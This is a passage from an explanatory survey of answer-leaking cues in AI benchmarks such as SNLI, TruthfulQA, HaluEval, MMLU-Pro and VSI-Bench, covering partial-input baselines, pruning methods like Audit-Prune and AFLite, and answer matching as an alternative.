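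Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They tested three leading models of the time, which also received the premise. The best scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models relied heavily on the cues. That is plausible, although the hard items may also be harder for a reader who ignores the cues. A model that copied the classifier's answers would have scored zero on the hard items, so the best model had some other way of answering most of them.

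Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten data sets, with a neural network as the classifier. It beat the majority baseline on six of them and gave the most common label every time on the other four. The relative gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the data set, as in SNLI (69.0%, compared with a baseline of 34.3%), but other ways of building a data set left cues too. On one data set, which researchers had generated by applying templates to linguistic annotations, the classifier scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the majority baseline and 80.6% for the best published result from a model given both sentences.

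Poliak and colleagues also distinguished two ways a classifier could succeed without the premise. It could use general knowledge, for example to recognise that "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", a hypothesis in one of the data sets, is true. They thought this might be a justifiable part of understanding language, even if it went against the spirit of the task. They were less comfortable with a classifier that relied on statistical quirks of the data.

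A match between a baseline and a full model suggests a shortcut only when both scores are high. A hypothesis-only classifier can also match a full model because both do badly. On one part of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a later and much harder data set, a model trained on both sentences scored 43.3% and one trained on hypotheses alone scored 42.6%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The full model had learned to use premises well enough to score 86% on MultiNLI, so the most likely explanation is that these items were too hard for it.

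Hypotheses written by language models contain stronger clues to the label than those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and trained naive Bayes classifiers on the individual words in the hypotheses. These classifiers scored 64% on the human-written items, 80% on Mistral 7B's, 85% on Llama 2's and 92% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. The classifier trained on human-written items scored higher on GPT-4's items (82%) than on human-written ones, so many of the clues must be the same.

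### TruthfulQA without its questions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Its designers meant models to answer in their own words, and wrote lists of true and false reference answers to help with grading. The lists contain many paraphrases so that a grader would recognise an answer however a model worded it. The designers also made a multiple-choice version, with one true option and four or five false ones from the lists, and in that version the paraphrases became cues to the correct answer.

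*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) describes two tricks for choosing an answer without seeing the question. One is to eliminate any option that implies another, since only one can be right. For a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", the options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana and the loss of childhood innocence. The two options about smoking are equivalent, so neither can be right. The other trick is to pick the odd one out. If five options describe misfortunes and the sixth is that nothing happens, the sixth is probably right.

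Turner and Kurzeja went through 256 questions by hand and found only 37 on which neither trick helped. Picking the odd one out every time would score 73%. A small decision tree that uses the tricks to rule out options and then guesses among the rest would in theory score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its release.

The theoretical figure relies on a person's judgement of which options imply others and which one stands out. When Turner and Kurzeja built the tree, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro make both judgements from the answer options alone, and the tree scored 66.6%. The tree is trivial, but it depends on a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another, which takes real understanding of language, so this is not a simple classifier in the full sense. It is a partial-input baseline, and its score shows that a capable reader can answer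 most of these questions correctly without seeing them.

The theoretical figure of 79.6% may also be slightly too high. A reader, Alex Cloud, found a logical flaw in the original elimination trick, and Turner and Kurzeja lowered their estimate of the share of questions that elimination alone settles from 38.2% to at least 25%. They did not relabel the 256 questions, so they kept the 79.6% figure and added a warning. They doubted that the error changed any of their conclusions, and the 66.6% result is good reason to agree.

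The TruthfulQA team saw a draft of the criticism and responded with a new version. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) gave each question only one true and one false answer, so that neither could be the odd one out. They chose the false answers by hand to express the relevant misconception, and matched them to the true ones in format and length where possible.

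Evans and colleagues also argued that models had probably not been exploiting the old version. If the extra options had revealed the answer, capable models should have done better with them, yet nearly all the models they tested did better on the binary version. But guessing scores 50% on the binary version and only about 22% on the old one, which weakens this evidence. If a model scored 80% on the old version and 85% on the binary one, its Cohen's kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.70. The scores on the two versions were also highly correlated, but that could happen even if the cues had raised every model's score.

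A better reason to trust the earliest scores is that the original code calculated the model's probability for each option separately and took the highest. The model was never given the options together, so it could not pick the odd one out. Later users often put all the options in the prompt, which makes this possible. Evans and colleagues recommended the binary version because future models might choose answers this way.

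Neither argument applies to models that have seen examples. Turner and Kurzeja report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% with 256 solved questions in its prompt, when the best published score was 80.8%. It may have learned the tricks from the examples, or what kind of answer the designers counted as true.

### Six surface features

The binary version has different cues. The logistic regression in *Judging by the Cover* that got 68.9% of the answers right used six features, which Namjoo and colleagues call SURFACE6. For each answer, these are:

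- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedging words, such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of those words
- the ratio of different words to total words

The AUC was 0.715 when both answers to a question were always in the same fold. Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so a rule that accepts only answers with such an opening would be right 59.5% of the time. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. The AUC falls to 0.592 without the two negation features, leaving a modest signal from length and style.

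Namjoo and colleagues say the classifier's 68.9% is higher than the top score on LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA* leaderboard in May 2026, which they give as 66.9% for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. At the end of that month, however, the leaderboard had Granite in second place, behind Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE with 77.5%. By September, they said instead that the classifier beat 16 of the 18 listed models.

Neither version of the comparison is very informative. The list consists mainly of small or older open models, and none of its scores has been independently verified. It also covers the original 817 questions, while the classifier worked on the 790 pairs. As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier was doing a different task from the models, since it never had the questions. It labelled answers one at a time, after training on hundreds of others. A more useful reference point is Claude 3.5 Sonnet,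 the strongest model Evans and colleagues tested, which they judged to be already close to human performance on the binary version. A classifier using six surface features falls far short of that, so those features can account for only part of a strong model's score.

The same audit found larger leaks elsewhere, including in HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from hallucinated ones written by a language model. SURFACE6 reached an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4% on it. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length and style features, the AUC drops to 0.544. Turner and Kurzeja had found that a rule labeling any answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated gets 93.3% right. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%, so it was clearly not following that rule, but a model trained on the data would soon learn it.

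Benchmarks that reuse items also reuse the cues in them. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, and a classifier that sees only the answers has an AUC of 0.971 on those items. A set of 95 TruthfulQA questions, which other researchers chose as a smaller substitute for the full benchmark, has about the same leak as the original.

On MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same kind as HaluEval, the classifier's AUC was 0.821. Length alone gives 0.710 there, so other features contribute. The AUC was 0.641 on MultiNLI, 0.591 on SNLI and close to 0.5 on several others, including PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning (0.509). On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the AUC was only 0.542. The classifier's accuracy there was 75.0%, but three of every four options are wrong, so calling every option wrong also scores 75%.

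A low score on this audit is weak reassurance. SNLI scores only 0.591, yet a classifier that sees the actual words gets two thirds of SNLI right. SURFACE6 has only six features, which Namjoo and colleagues designed with TruthfulQA in mind.

### Is "no" a cue or an answer?

TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so the truthful answer is often a denial. For example, the correct answer to what happens when someone breaks a mirror is "nothing in particular." Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate in these answers. When they wrote a separate set of neutral questions for a later test, they avoided yes-or-no questions about misconceptions, because that format tends to put the negation in the true answer. On this view, a classifier that detects negation has learned part of what distinguishes truthful answers on this benchmark.

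A model can earn points on TruthfulQA by habitually denying claims, whether or not it has learned anything about the subject. A model that rejected every surprising claim would do well on superstitions, but it would also wrongly deny that bananas are slightly radioactive. TruthfulQA has too few items where denial is wrong to distinguish that model from one that can identify which surprising claims are false. Negation therefore works as a surface cue in this benchmark, even though it is there for a good reason.

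Deleting questions about superstitions because the right answer is "nothing happens" would weaken that cue, but it would also remove fair tests of truthfulness. Adding questions about surprising truths that people tend to deny would weaken the cue without that loss, but someone would have to write them and check the answers.

### Removing the cue by deleting pairs

Namjoo and colleagues chose deletion, which has the advantage that every remaining item is one the designers had already checked. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, has four steps:

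1. Fit a logistic regression to the six features of all the answers, and measure its cross-validated AUC.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues the classifier uses.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score, then refit the classifier and rescore the pairs. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen target.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that leave the AUC within the target, until no more will fit.

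The score in the second step is a sum over the features:

b = Σ |β| × |d|

For each feature, β is the classifier's weight and d is the difference between the pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations. The sum includes only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the average pair. A pair whose true answer starts with "No" and whose false answer is a plain statement therefore gets a high score. If the negation is in the false answer instead, the negation features add nothing to the score, and the pair tends to stay in the benchmark, where it helps cancel the cue.

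Refitting after each deletion addresses a problem that Gururangan and colleagues pointed out. If a designer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels. Audit-Prune would detect that reversal at the next fit, at least for its own six features. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

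With a target of 0.53, the procedure kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and restored. The AUC on these pairs was 0.528 and the accuracy was 52.2%. Both figures make the shorter benchmark look somewhat better than it is, because the procedure used the same AUC to choose the pairs. The shorter benchmark ranks 14 open models in nearly the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random selections of 476 pairs have an average correlation of 0.961, though 8% of them fall below 0.915.

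The deletions fell unevenly across topics. Audit-Prune kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics. Treating negation purely as a cue caused some of this unevenness. The shorter version has very few pairs left for testing whether a model repeats superstitions.

Namjoo and colleagues compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an earlier method that deletes the items that simple classifiers predict most easily from a neural network's representation of the text. With 476 pairs left, the SURFACE6 AUC was 0.528 for Audit-Prune, 0.603 for AFLite and 0.715 for random deletion. They say this is unsurprising, since Audit-Prune targets those six features and AFLite does not. A fairer comparison would measure both selections with a probe that neither method had used.

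Their test with reversed cues is more informative. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write new questions about misconceptions, swapping the usual styles of the true and false answers. Each false answer opens with a negation, hedges and is longer than the true answer, which is a short, plain statement. For example, the false answer on whether juice cleanses detoxify the body begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second language model checked the answers, then the researchers checked them against written sources and kept 131 pairs. They also made 131 pairs of ordinary factual questions whose answers had no prescribed style.

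They then trained classifiers on TruthfulQA to tell true statements from false ones. Each was a logistic regression on the internal representations of a small language model, and they used nine such models. These were the results on the reversed pairs for the five that changed by a statistically significant amount, where guessing scores 50%:

| Language model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 kept pairs |
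|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

Scores well below 50% mean that the classifiers had learned to choose answers written in the style of a true answer over answers that were true. Training the five classifiers in the table on 476 random pairs did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs. None of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly on the ordinary questions, and the other four classifiers' scores also changed little on the reversed pairs. Two of the five still scored below 50% after pruning, so pruning reduced the problem without eliminating it.

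The false answers in this test are also rather contorted, because it is hard to write a natural sentence that opens with a negation and still asserts a myth, and this may cause some of the errors. The test concerns classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, so it provides little evidence about a large model that answers zero-shot. It is most clearly relevant to people who use benchmark data to train truth detectors.

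### A language model as the probe

Six features set a low bar for a probe. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues used a much stronger one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to pick the right option from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test items and scored the model on the other half. It scored as follows:

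| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, binary version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMLU draws on human examinations in many subjects. MMLU-Pro is a harder version whose designers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. That should have made guesses much less likely to be right, yet the score without the question rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues suspect that language models write wrong options in a recognisable way. YourBench, a tool that has a language model write both the questions and all the options, produced a replica of MMLU. The probe scored 61% on this replica, compared with 39% on the original. MMMU-Pro consists of questions about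 images, and the probe had neither the image nor the question.

Some of the cues are easy to spot afterwards. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, nine options give a number with the unit J/K, and the tenth, which is correct, is 0 with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is a list roughly twice as long as the others.

Qwen3-4B is a stronger probe than a random forest because it can pick up patterns of wording that no one would think to list as features, and because it has general knowledge from its original training. Given "the seeds pass through your digestive system" and "you grow watermelons in your stomach", it can choose the true statement without the question by using the knowledge that TruthfulQA is supposed to test. It might also infer the question from the options, or have memorized the item from its training data. A forest trained on counts can do none of this.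 Qwen3-4B's 83% therefore shows that the question is mostly unnecessary on the binary version, but unlike the logistic regression's 68.9% from six surface features, it is poor evidence that a model can do well without knowledge of the facts. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen3-4B received both answers together and the logistic regression scored each one separately.

Some evidence suggests that cues account for a good part of these scores. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone. Fine-tuning on other questions' options raised this to 41%, though it is unlikely to have taught the model much law or chemistry. Chandak and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model. It did about as well as the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag, but learned nothing on the benchmarks with ten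 options.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, addresses the ambiguity more directly. It asks a model to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. A second prompt checks whether the guessed question is close enough to the original that knowing the answer to the guess would also answer the original. If a model often picks the right option but guesses the wrong question, it is probably not reconstructing the question. It could still be recognising a true statement, so for a benchmark like TruthfulQA the check rules out only one of the innocent explanations.

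GoldenSwag shows that models can still learn to answer a cleaned benchmark without seeing the question. Other researchers had found that models could answer up to 70% of HellaSwag when prompted without the question, and they made GoldenSwag by selecting items on which this worked less well. But Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the options alone, scored 93% on GoldenSwag, six points more than on HellaSwag. The selection had removed cues that models could use without fine-tuning but left many that they could learn with it. Audit-Prune has the same weakness in principle, because it guarantees a low score only for the classifier it uses.

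*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a similar problem with a bank of legal exam questions. Neither filtering the items nor rewriting the wrong options stopped models from answering correctly without seeing the question. Ovcharov then gave the two models that did this best the same blind test on 1,655 items from LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams. Both scored no better than chance.

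The difference arises because LEXam puts its content in the question. Every option is at most 33 characters long and refers to numbered statements in the question, as in "ii and iii", so the options can't be judged without it. A classifier trained on LEXam's answer key might still learn that some combinations are right more often than others, but a designer can fix that by balancing a short list of combinations, which is far easier than balancing the wording of thousands of sentences.

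### Asking without options

Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the answer options. In answer matching, the tested model gets only the question and writes its own answer, so it can't use cues in the options. A second language model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues tested whether the second model can be trusted to grade, starting with MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check. They measured agreement with the software using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when matching responses to the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with the reference answer but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for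 problems that the model could not solve without seeing the options. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the best matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

The method also cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. It made the benchmarks harder. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored about 60%. This drop doesn't measure cheating, because options also help honest solvers, who can notice that their result isn't on the list and look for the mistake.

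Answer matching works only for questions that make sense without options and have a single correct answer, apart from differences in wording. An automatic filter for such questions kept only about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000. Two of the researchers reviewed answers to 800 of those and accepted only 493 of the questions. Law, psychology and history lost the most. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit, for instance by giving a vague answer or several at once. Developers would have a reason to try this if the method became standard.

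For TruthfulQA, answer matching would be close to the original design, in which models wrote their own answers and graders compared them with the reference lists. Many of its questions have several acceptable answers, so a matcher would need those lists and not just one true answer per question. Models could still give denials out of habit, since they can write "nothing happens" as easily as choose it. Removing the options changes nothing on a puzzle whose only possible answers are yes and no, because any cue is in the puzzle itself.

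## Benchmarks produced by templates and by language models

A generator repeats the same patterns across thousands of items, and some of those patterns correlate with the answer. The correlation may come from the source material, since questions about real rooms reflect what is typical of those rooms. It may also come from sampling, if a program makes its "no" items by a different method from its "yes" items. Language models add another source, because they tend to reuse the same few ideas when writing thousands of false statements.

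### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues made the most detailed study of template benchmarks, including VSI-Bench. Programs wrote most of VSI-Bench's questions from annotated scans of rooms. For one type, the program inserts an object's name into a question about the length of its longest side, then takes the answer from the annotations.

The Test-set Stress-Test hides a benchmark's images or videos and applies five-fold cross-validation to the remaining text. One version uses a random forest, and the other fine-tunes the language model Qwen2-7B. Each question gets its own held-out score. With Qwen2-7B, the score is the probability the model gave to the right option or, for a numerical question, how close its answer was. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions, and a designer can use the individual scores to find the questions that are easiest to answer without the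 images or videos.

A separate training set from the same generator would reveal many of the same patterns. But a test set can also have accidental patterns of its own, for instance from how people filtered it, and most benchmarks of this kind have no training set.

Templated questions suit a random forest because each object's name is always in the same place, so a short script can extract it. The researchers added statistics from the training folds, such as how often each object had been the correct answer. With features like these, the forest scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench and 56.1 on CV-Bench. The VSI-Bench score falls to 38.8 if all the questions about a scene stay in one fold, which is still above the frequency baseline of 34.0.

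Simple counts reveal some of the cues. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear. Bookcases appear in 42 cases and are never the closer object, presumably because they stand against walls.

The forest scored 61.4 on object sizes, compared with 29.9 for the frequency baseline, mostly by giving the typical size of each kind of object. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that always answers "90" will be nearly right without seeing the video. Answering with the average doesn't work for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. A designer can respond by dropping dishwashers or finding objects whose sizes vary more.

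### Cues in the data and knowledge in the model

A random forest knows nothing before training, whereas Qwen2-7B already knows roughly how big a dishwasher is. Brown and colleagues therefore also scored Qwen2-7B zero-shot on the same text and treated the difference as what it had learned from the other folds. These are its scores without images or videos (they calculated the gains before rounding):

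| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains are the ones built from templates. The exact size of the CV-Bench gain is uncertain, since it ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated training runs and different folds.

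MMMU has questions with images from many academic subjects, and they were not generated from templates. Training on MMMU barely improved Qwen2-7B by one measure and raised its share of correct choices by about 5 points. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It had no training on the other folds, so the most likely explanation is that it already knew enough about the subjects. A comparison of three sizes of one vision model supports this explanation. With the images hidden, the larger versions did better on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

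A model can answer a question about an image without seeing it by using a knowledge-based shortcut, which draws on what the model already knows about the world, or a statistical shortcut, which draws on patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. A random forest can find only statistical shortcuts. If the forest scores at chance on a benchmark like MMMU, a large model may still be able to answer half the questions without seeing the images.

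A blind zero-shot test has the opposite weakness. Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, which contains questions selected to require the image, and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Both scores are close to chance, so the benchmarks look equally sound by this test. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, so an audit needs both tests.

The distinction is less clear for individual questions. The usual size of a dishwasher is both a fact about the world and a statistic of VSI-Bench, and a model can get it from either. Qwen2-7B evidently used little such knowledge before training, since training raised its score on the numerical questions from 24.0 to 46.0. A larger model might have answered more of the questions correctly before training.

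### Learning the cues without the test set

Developers don't normally train a model on the test answers, but they may train it on similar data, which contain the same cues if they come from the same generator. Brown and colleagues tested this by using VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions from scenes outside the test set. They fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on these questions and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the videos.

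Fine-tuning raised the model's score with the videos from 36.7 to 57.1, a gain of 20.4 points that would normally count as a large improvement in spatial reasoning. It also raised the score without the videos by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7, which is higher than the model had scored with the videos before fine-tuning.

Almost equal gains with and without the video don't prove that the model learned nothing visual, because it may answer some questions from the video when it has one and fall back on typical answers when it doesn't. But a developer who reported only the gain with video would have little basis for attributing it to better vision. Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped, since the model never trained on them.

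### Give-away words

The language models in the previous section's studies left strong cues in the answers they wrote. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, examined how few words a classifier needs, again using hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote under SNLI's original instructions.

They defined a give-away word as one that occurs with a particular label at least 80% of the time. For a word w and a label l, the share is the number of hypotheses with both divided by the number with w. Each data set had 133,629 training pairs, and these are some of the most frequent give-away words:

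| Writer | Word | Label | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | sleeping | contradicts | 84% | 1,747 |
| GPT-4 | swimming | contradicts | 92% | 16,281 |
| GPT-4 | outdoors | implied | 97% | 8,182 |
| Mistral 7B | There | implied | 99% | 16,707 |
| Llama 2 | Someone | neither | 100% | 4,092 |

Text written by people and by models has similar patterns, but the models' text is far more repetitive. Naive Bayes classifiers using only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model's data, where guessing gives about 33%, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. BERT, fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the models' data and 72% on SNLI.

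The instructions partly explain this. Two of Llama 2's give-away words, "someone" and "catch", come from the prompt's example of a "neither" hypothesis. Crowd workers received the same example, but a language model is more likely to copy it thousands of times.

Checking the items one by one would not have caught the problem. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each data set and agreed with the label on 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs and 92.7% of SNLI's. A contradiction about swimming in a pool is valid on its own, and the cue appears only when someone counts how many other contradictions are about the same thing.

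### Documents that name their own labels

A label in the prompt can also end up directly in the generated text. Language models wrote 62,899 documents for *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), a benchmark of library cataloguing, from specifications that included each document's subject and genre. One task is to assign each document to one of 21 broad subjects.

Logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 0.869 on that task. The score is F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken assignments, averaged over the subjects, with 1 being perfect. The best of four zero-shot language models scored 0.586. Bommarito warns that the comparison isn't like for like, because the classifier trained on 37,795 labelled documents and the language models saw none. The classifier also learned from those documents how the benchmark separates similar subjects, which a zero-shot model has to infer from the subjects'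 names.

A document about birds should contain the word "birds", so label words are not necessarily a fault. To judge whether the generated documents had too many, Bommarito checked whether the subject's name appeared in the first 200 words of each one. It appeared in 19.1% of them, compared with 6.1% of comparable passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books.

Bommarito then measured the effect on scores by deleting all the words in each document's own labels from one copy and the same number of random words from another. Deleting label words lowered subject scores by about 3.4 points out of 100 on the generated documents and 1.2 on the Gutenberg passages. Deleting random words made almost no difference, and the models' ranking barely changed. The generated documents therefore make the task somewhat easier than real ones would, but repeated labels account for only a small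 part of the classifier's score. Most of the score must come from other words, many of which are legitimate evidence of a document's subject.

The writing models repeated the topic words because the prompt gave them those exact words, whereas it only described the genre. Telling the models to develop the subject without using the topic words as labels reduced the share of documents that repeated them from 82.2% to 4.4% for one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% for another.

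AI agents now also write whole benchmarks, and the same kind of leak can be much worse in these. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes one meant to test whether a model notices when a reply to a reviewer dodges the request. Some of the supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes stating what the reply had left out. Baselines reached the ceiling, although the expected score in the benchmark's specification was below 0.6.

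### When generated answers leave few cues

Wrong answers written by a language model can't always be recognized as such. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) audits GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice items for training models to reason. For each item, the dataset's makers removed a passage from a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements, so only the right answer is original text.

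Xin trained gradient-boosted trees on five statistics of each option, such as how many rare words it has and how much its sentence lengths vary. The AUC was 0.562 over 315,499 options, far below the 0.973 that *Judging by the Cover* found on HaluEval QA. One likely reason is that the wrong answers had to fit the same gap as the original passage, which constrains their length and style. HaluEval QA's false answers, by contrast, are about five times as long as its true ones.

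However, the probe is weak. It had no access to the words themselves, and a classifier that uses a few surface statistics also detects few artifacts in SNLI.

The AUC on items about computer code was 0.416, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Xin read ten of these items and found that every wrong answer was the right answer with one small change, such as ">" in place of "<". That explains why the statistics don't separate the options, but not why the AUC is below 0.5, since reversing the classifier's ranking would give 0.584. The way Xin split the data may be responsible. If near-identical options from one item were in both the training and test sets, a correct option in the test set would have only wrong options as near-copies in the training set, and the trees would tend to classify it as wrong too. Logistic regression, which is less able to memorise, got 0.503.

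Xin also trained one small model on the original data and another on a paraphrased version without the cue, and found no sign that the first relied more on the cue. But the models scored 28% and 30% on four-option items, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither had learned much.

### Random strings as wrong answers

Programs that generate benchmarks often make items with the answer "no" by scrambling or sampling at random. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles about formal grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings of symbols. The model receives a grammar and a string and has to decide whether the rules can produce the string, which can take many steps. The program makes "yes" items by applying the rules at random. It makes "no" items by drawing symbols independently of one another and discarding any string that the grammar allows.

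Strings made in these two ways differ in simple features as well as in the answer. Suppose a grammar allows only two-symbol strings that start with a or c and end with b or d. Of the 12 other two-symbol strings that these four symbols can form, 8 start with b or d. If the two answers are equally common, a classifier that answers "yes" whenever the first symbol is a or c gets every "yes" string and two thirds of the "no" strings right, or 83% overall. It can learn that rule from labelled strings without ever seeing the grammar.

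Longer random strings tend to break a grammar's rules in many places, so a classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring symbols has many chances to detect a violation. Petty and colleagues intend RELIC only for zero-shot use, warning that a model given labelled examples could improve by learning which short runs of symbols are typical of each answer. The "yes" and "no" strings also aren't matched in length, though Petty and colleagues weighted the two answers equally in their analysis.

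Their software can also make "no" strings by changing a "yes" string as little as possible. In the small grammar, checking the first symbol would then catch only half of the "no" strings, for an overall accuracy of 75%, and it would catch a far smaller share of long strings with one error. They used the random strings because those were already hard enough for the models. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested in spring 2025, scored 70.4%, and every model fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

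With scores that low, there is little success for a shortcut to explain. Fine-tuning two small models on labelled strings didn't raise their scores either, so they failed to pick up whatever cues there were. One reason may be that each grammar has its own symbols and rules, so a pair of symbols that predicts "no" in one grammar may predict nothing in another. A random forest should do much better when trained on strings from one grammar than when trained across all 200. For the mixed set, it would need features that carry over between grammars, such as string length or the share of neighbouring symbol pairs that also occur in the grammar's rules.

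### A random forest that beat the language models

Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, compare three language models directly with a random forest. Their program encrypts files with seven kinds of cipher, and the task is to identify the cipher from the encrypted file. The language models scored 71.7% when they could see descriptive information such as the file name, which may include the name of the cipher, and 30.8% when they could not. Guessing gives 14.3%. A random forest trained on features of the files' bytes scored 69.2%.

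The forest learned from labelled examples with numerical features, while the language models received the file as text and had no training for the task. The forest also ran on 7,000 files, and the models ran on a different, smaller set. The 38-point gap therefore can't measure how much worse the models are at the same task, but it does show that the files contain a good deal of information the models did not use.

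That information was mostly the size of the file and whether it divides evenly into blocks. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes and DES on blocks of 8, so the length of a padded file can rule out a cipher. When Ibrahim and Salama removed the features describing byte statistics, the forest's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.8%.

File length is real evidence about the cipher, and forensic analysts use it too. But the benchmark was meant to test whether models can find statistical patterns in the encrypted bytes, and the forest reached 70% without doing that. File length does not inflate the low zero-shot scores, but a model fine-tuned on files from this program could more than double its score by learning to use it.

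### Deleting the predictable items

A designer who finds cues can delete the items that depend on them. AFLite, which Le Bras and colleagues analysed in 2020, made this approach well known. It uses a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the data. For each item, it records how often the classifiers that weren't trained on that item get it right. It deletes the items with the highest success rates and repeats the process on the rest. The classifiers usually receive the whole item, so they may get some items right from legitimate evidence rather than cues.

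Brown and colleagues adapted the loop to their stress-test and called it Iterative Bias Pruning. It repeatedly deletes a batch of the questions with the highest blind scores, retrains the classifier, and rescores the remaining questions. It stops when it has deleted a set number of questions or when no question scores above a threshold. As in Audit-Prune, retraining lets the classifier detect new cues that the deletions create.

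The version of VSI-Bench they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, did not come from this loop. They wrote filters by hand for each type of question, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. These are LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions:

| Model and benchmark | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
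| Original model, full VSI-Bench | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, full VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Original model, VSI-Bench-Debiased | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

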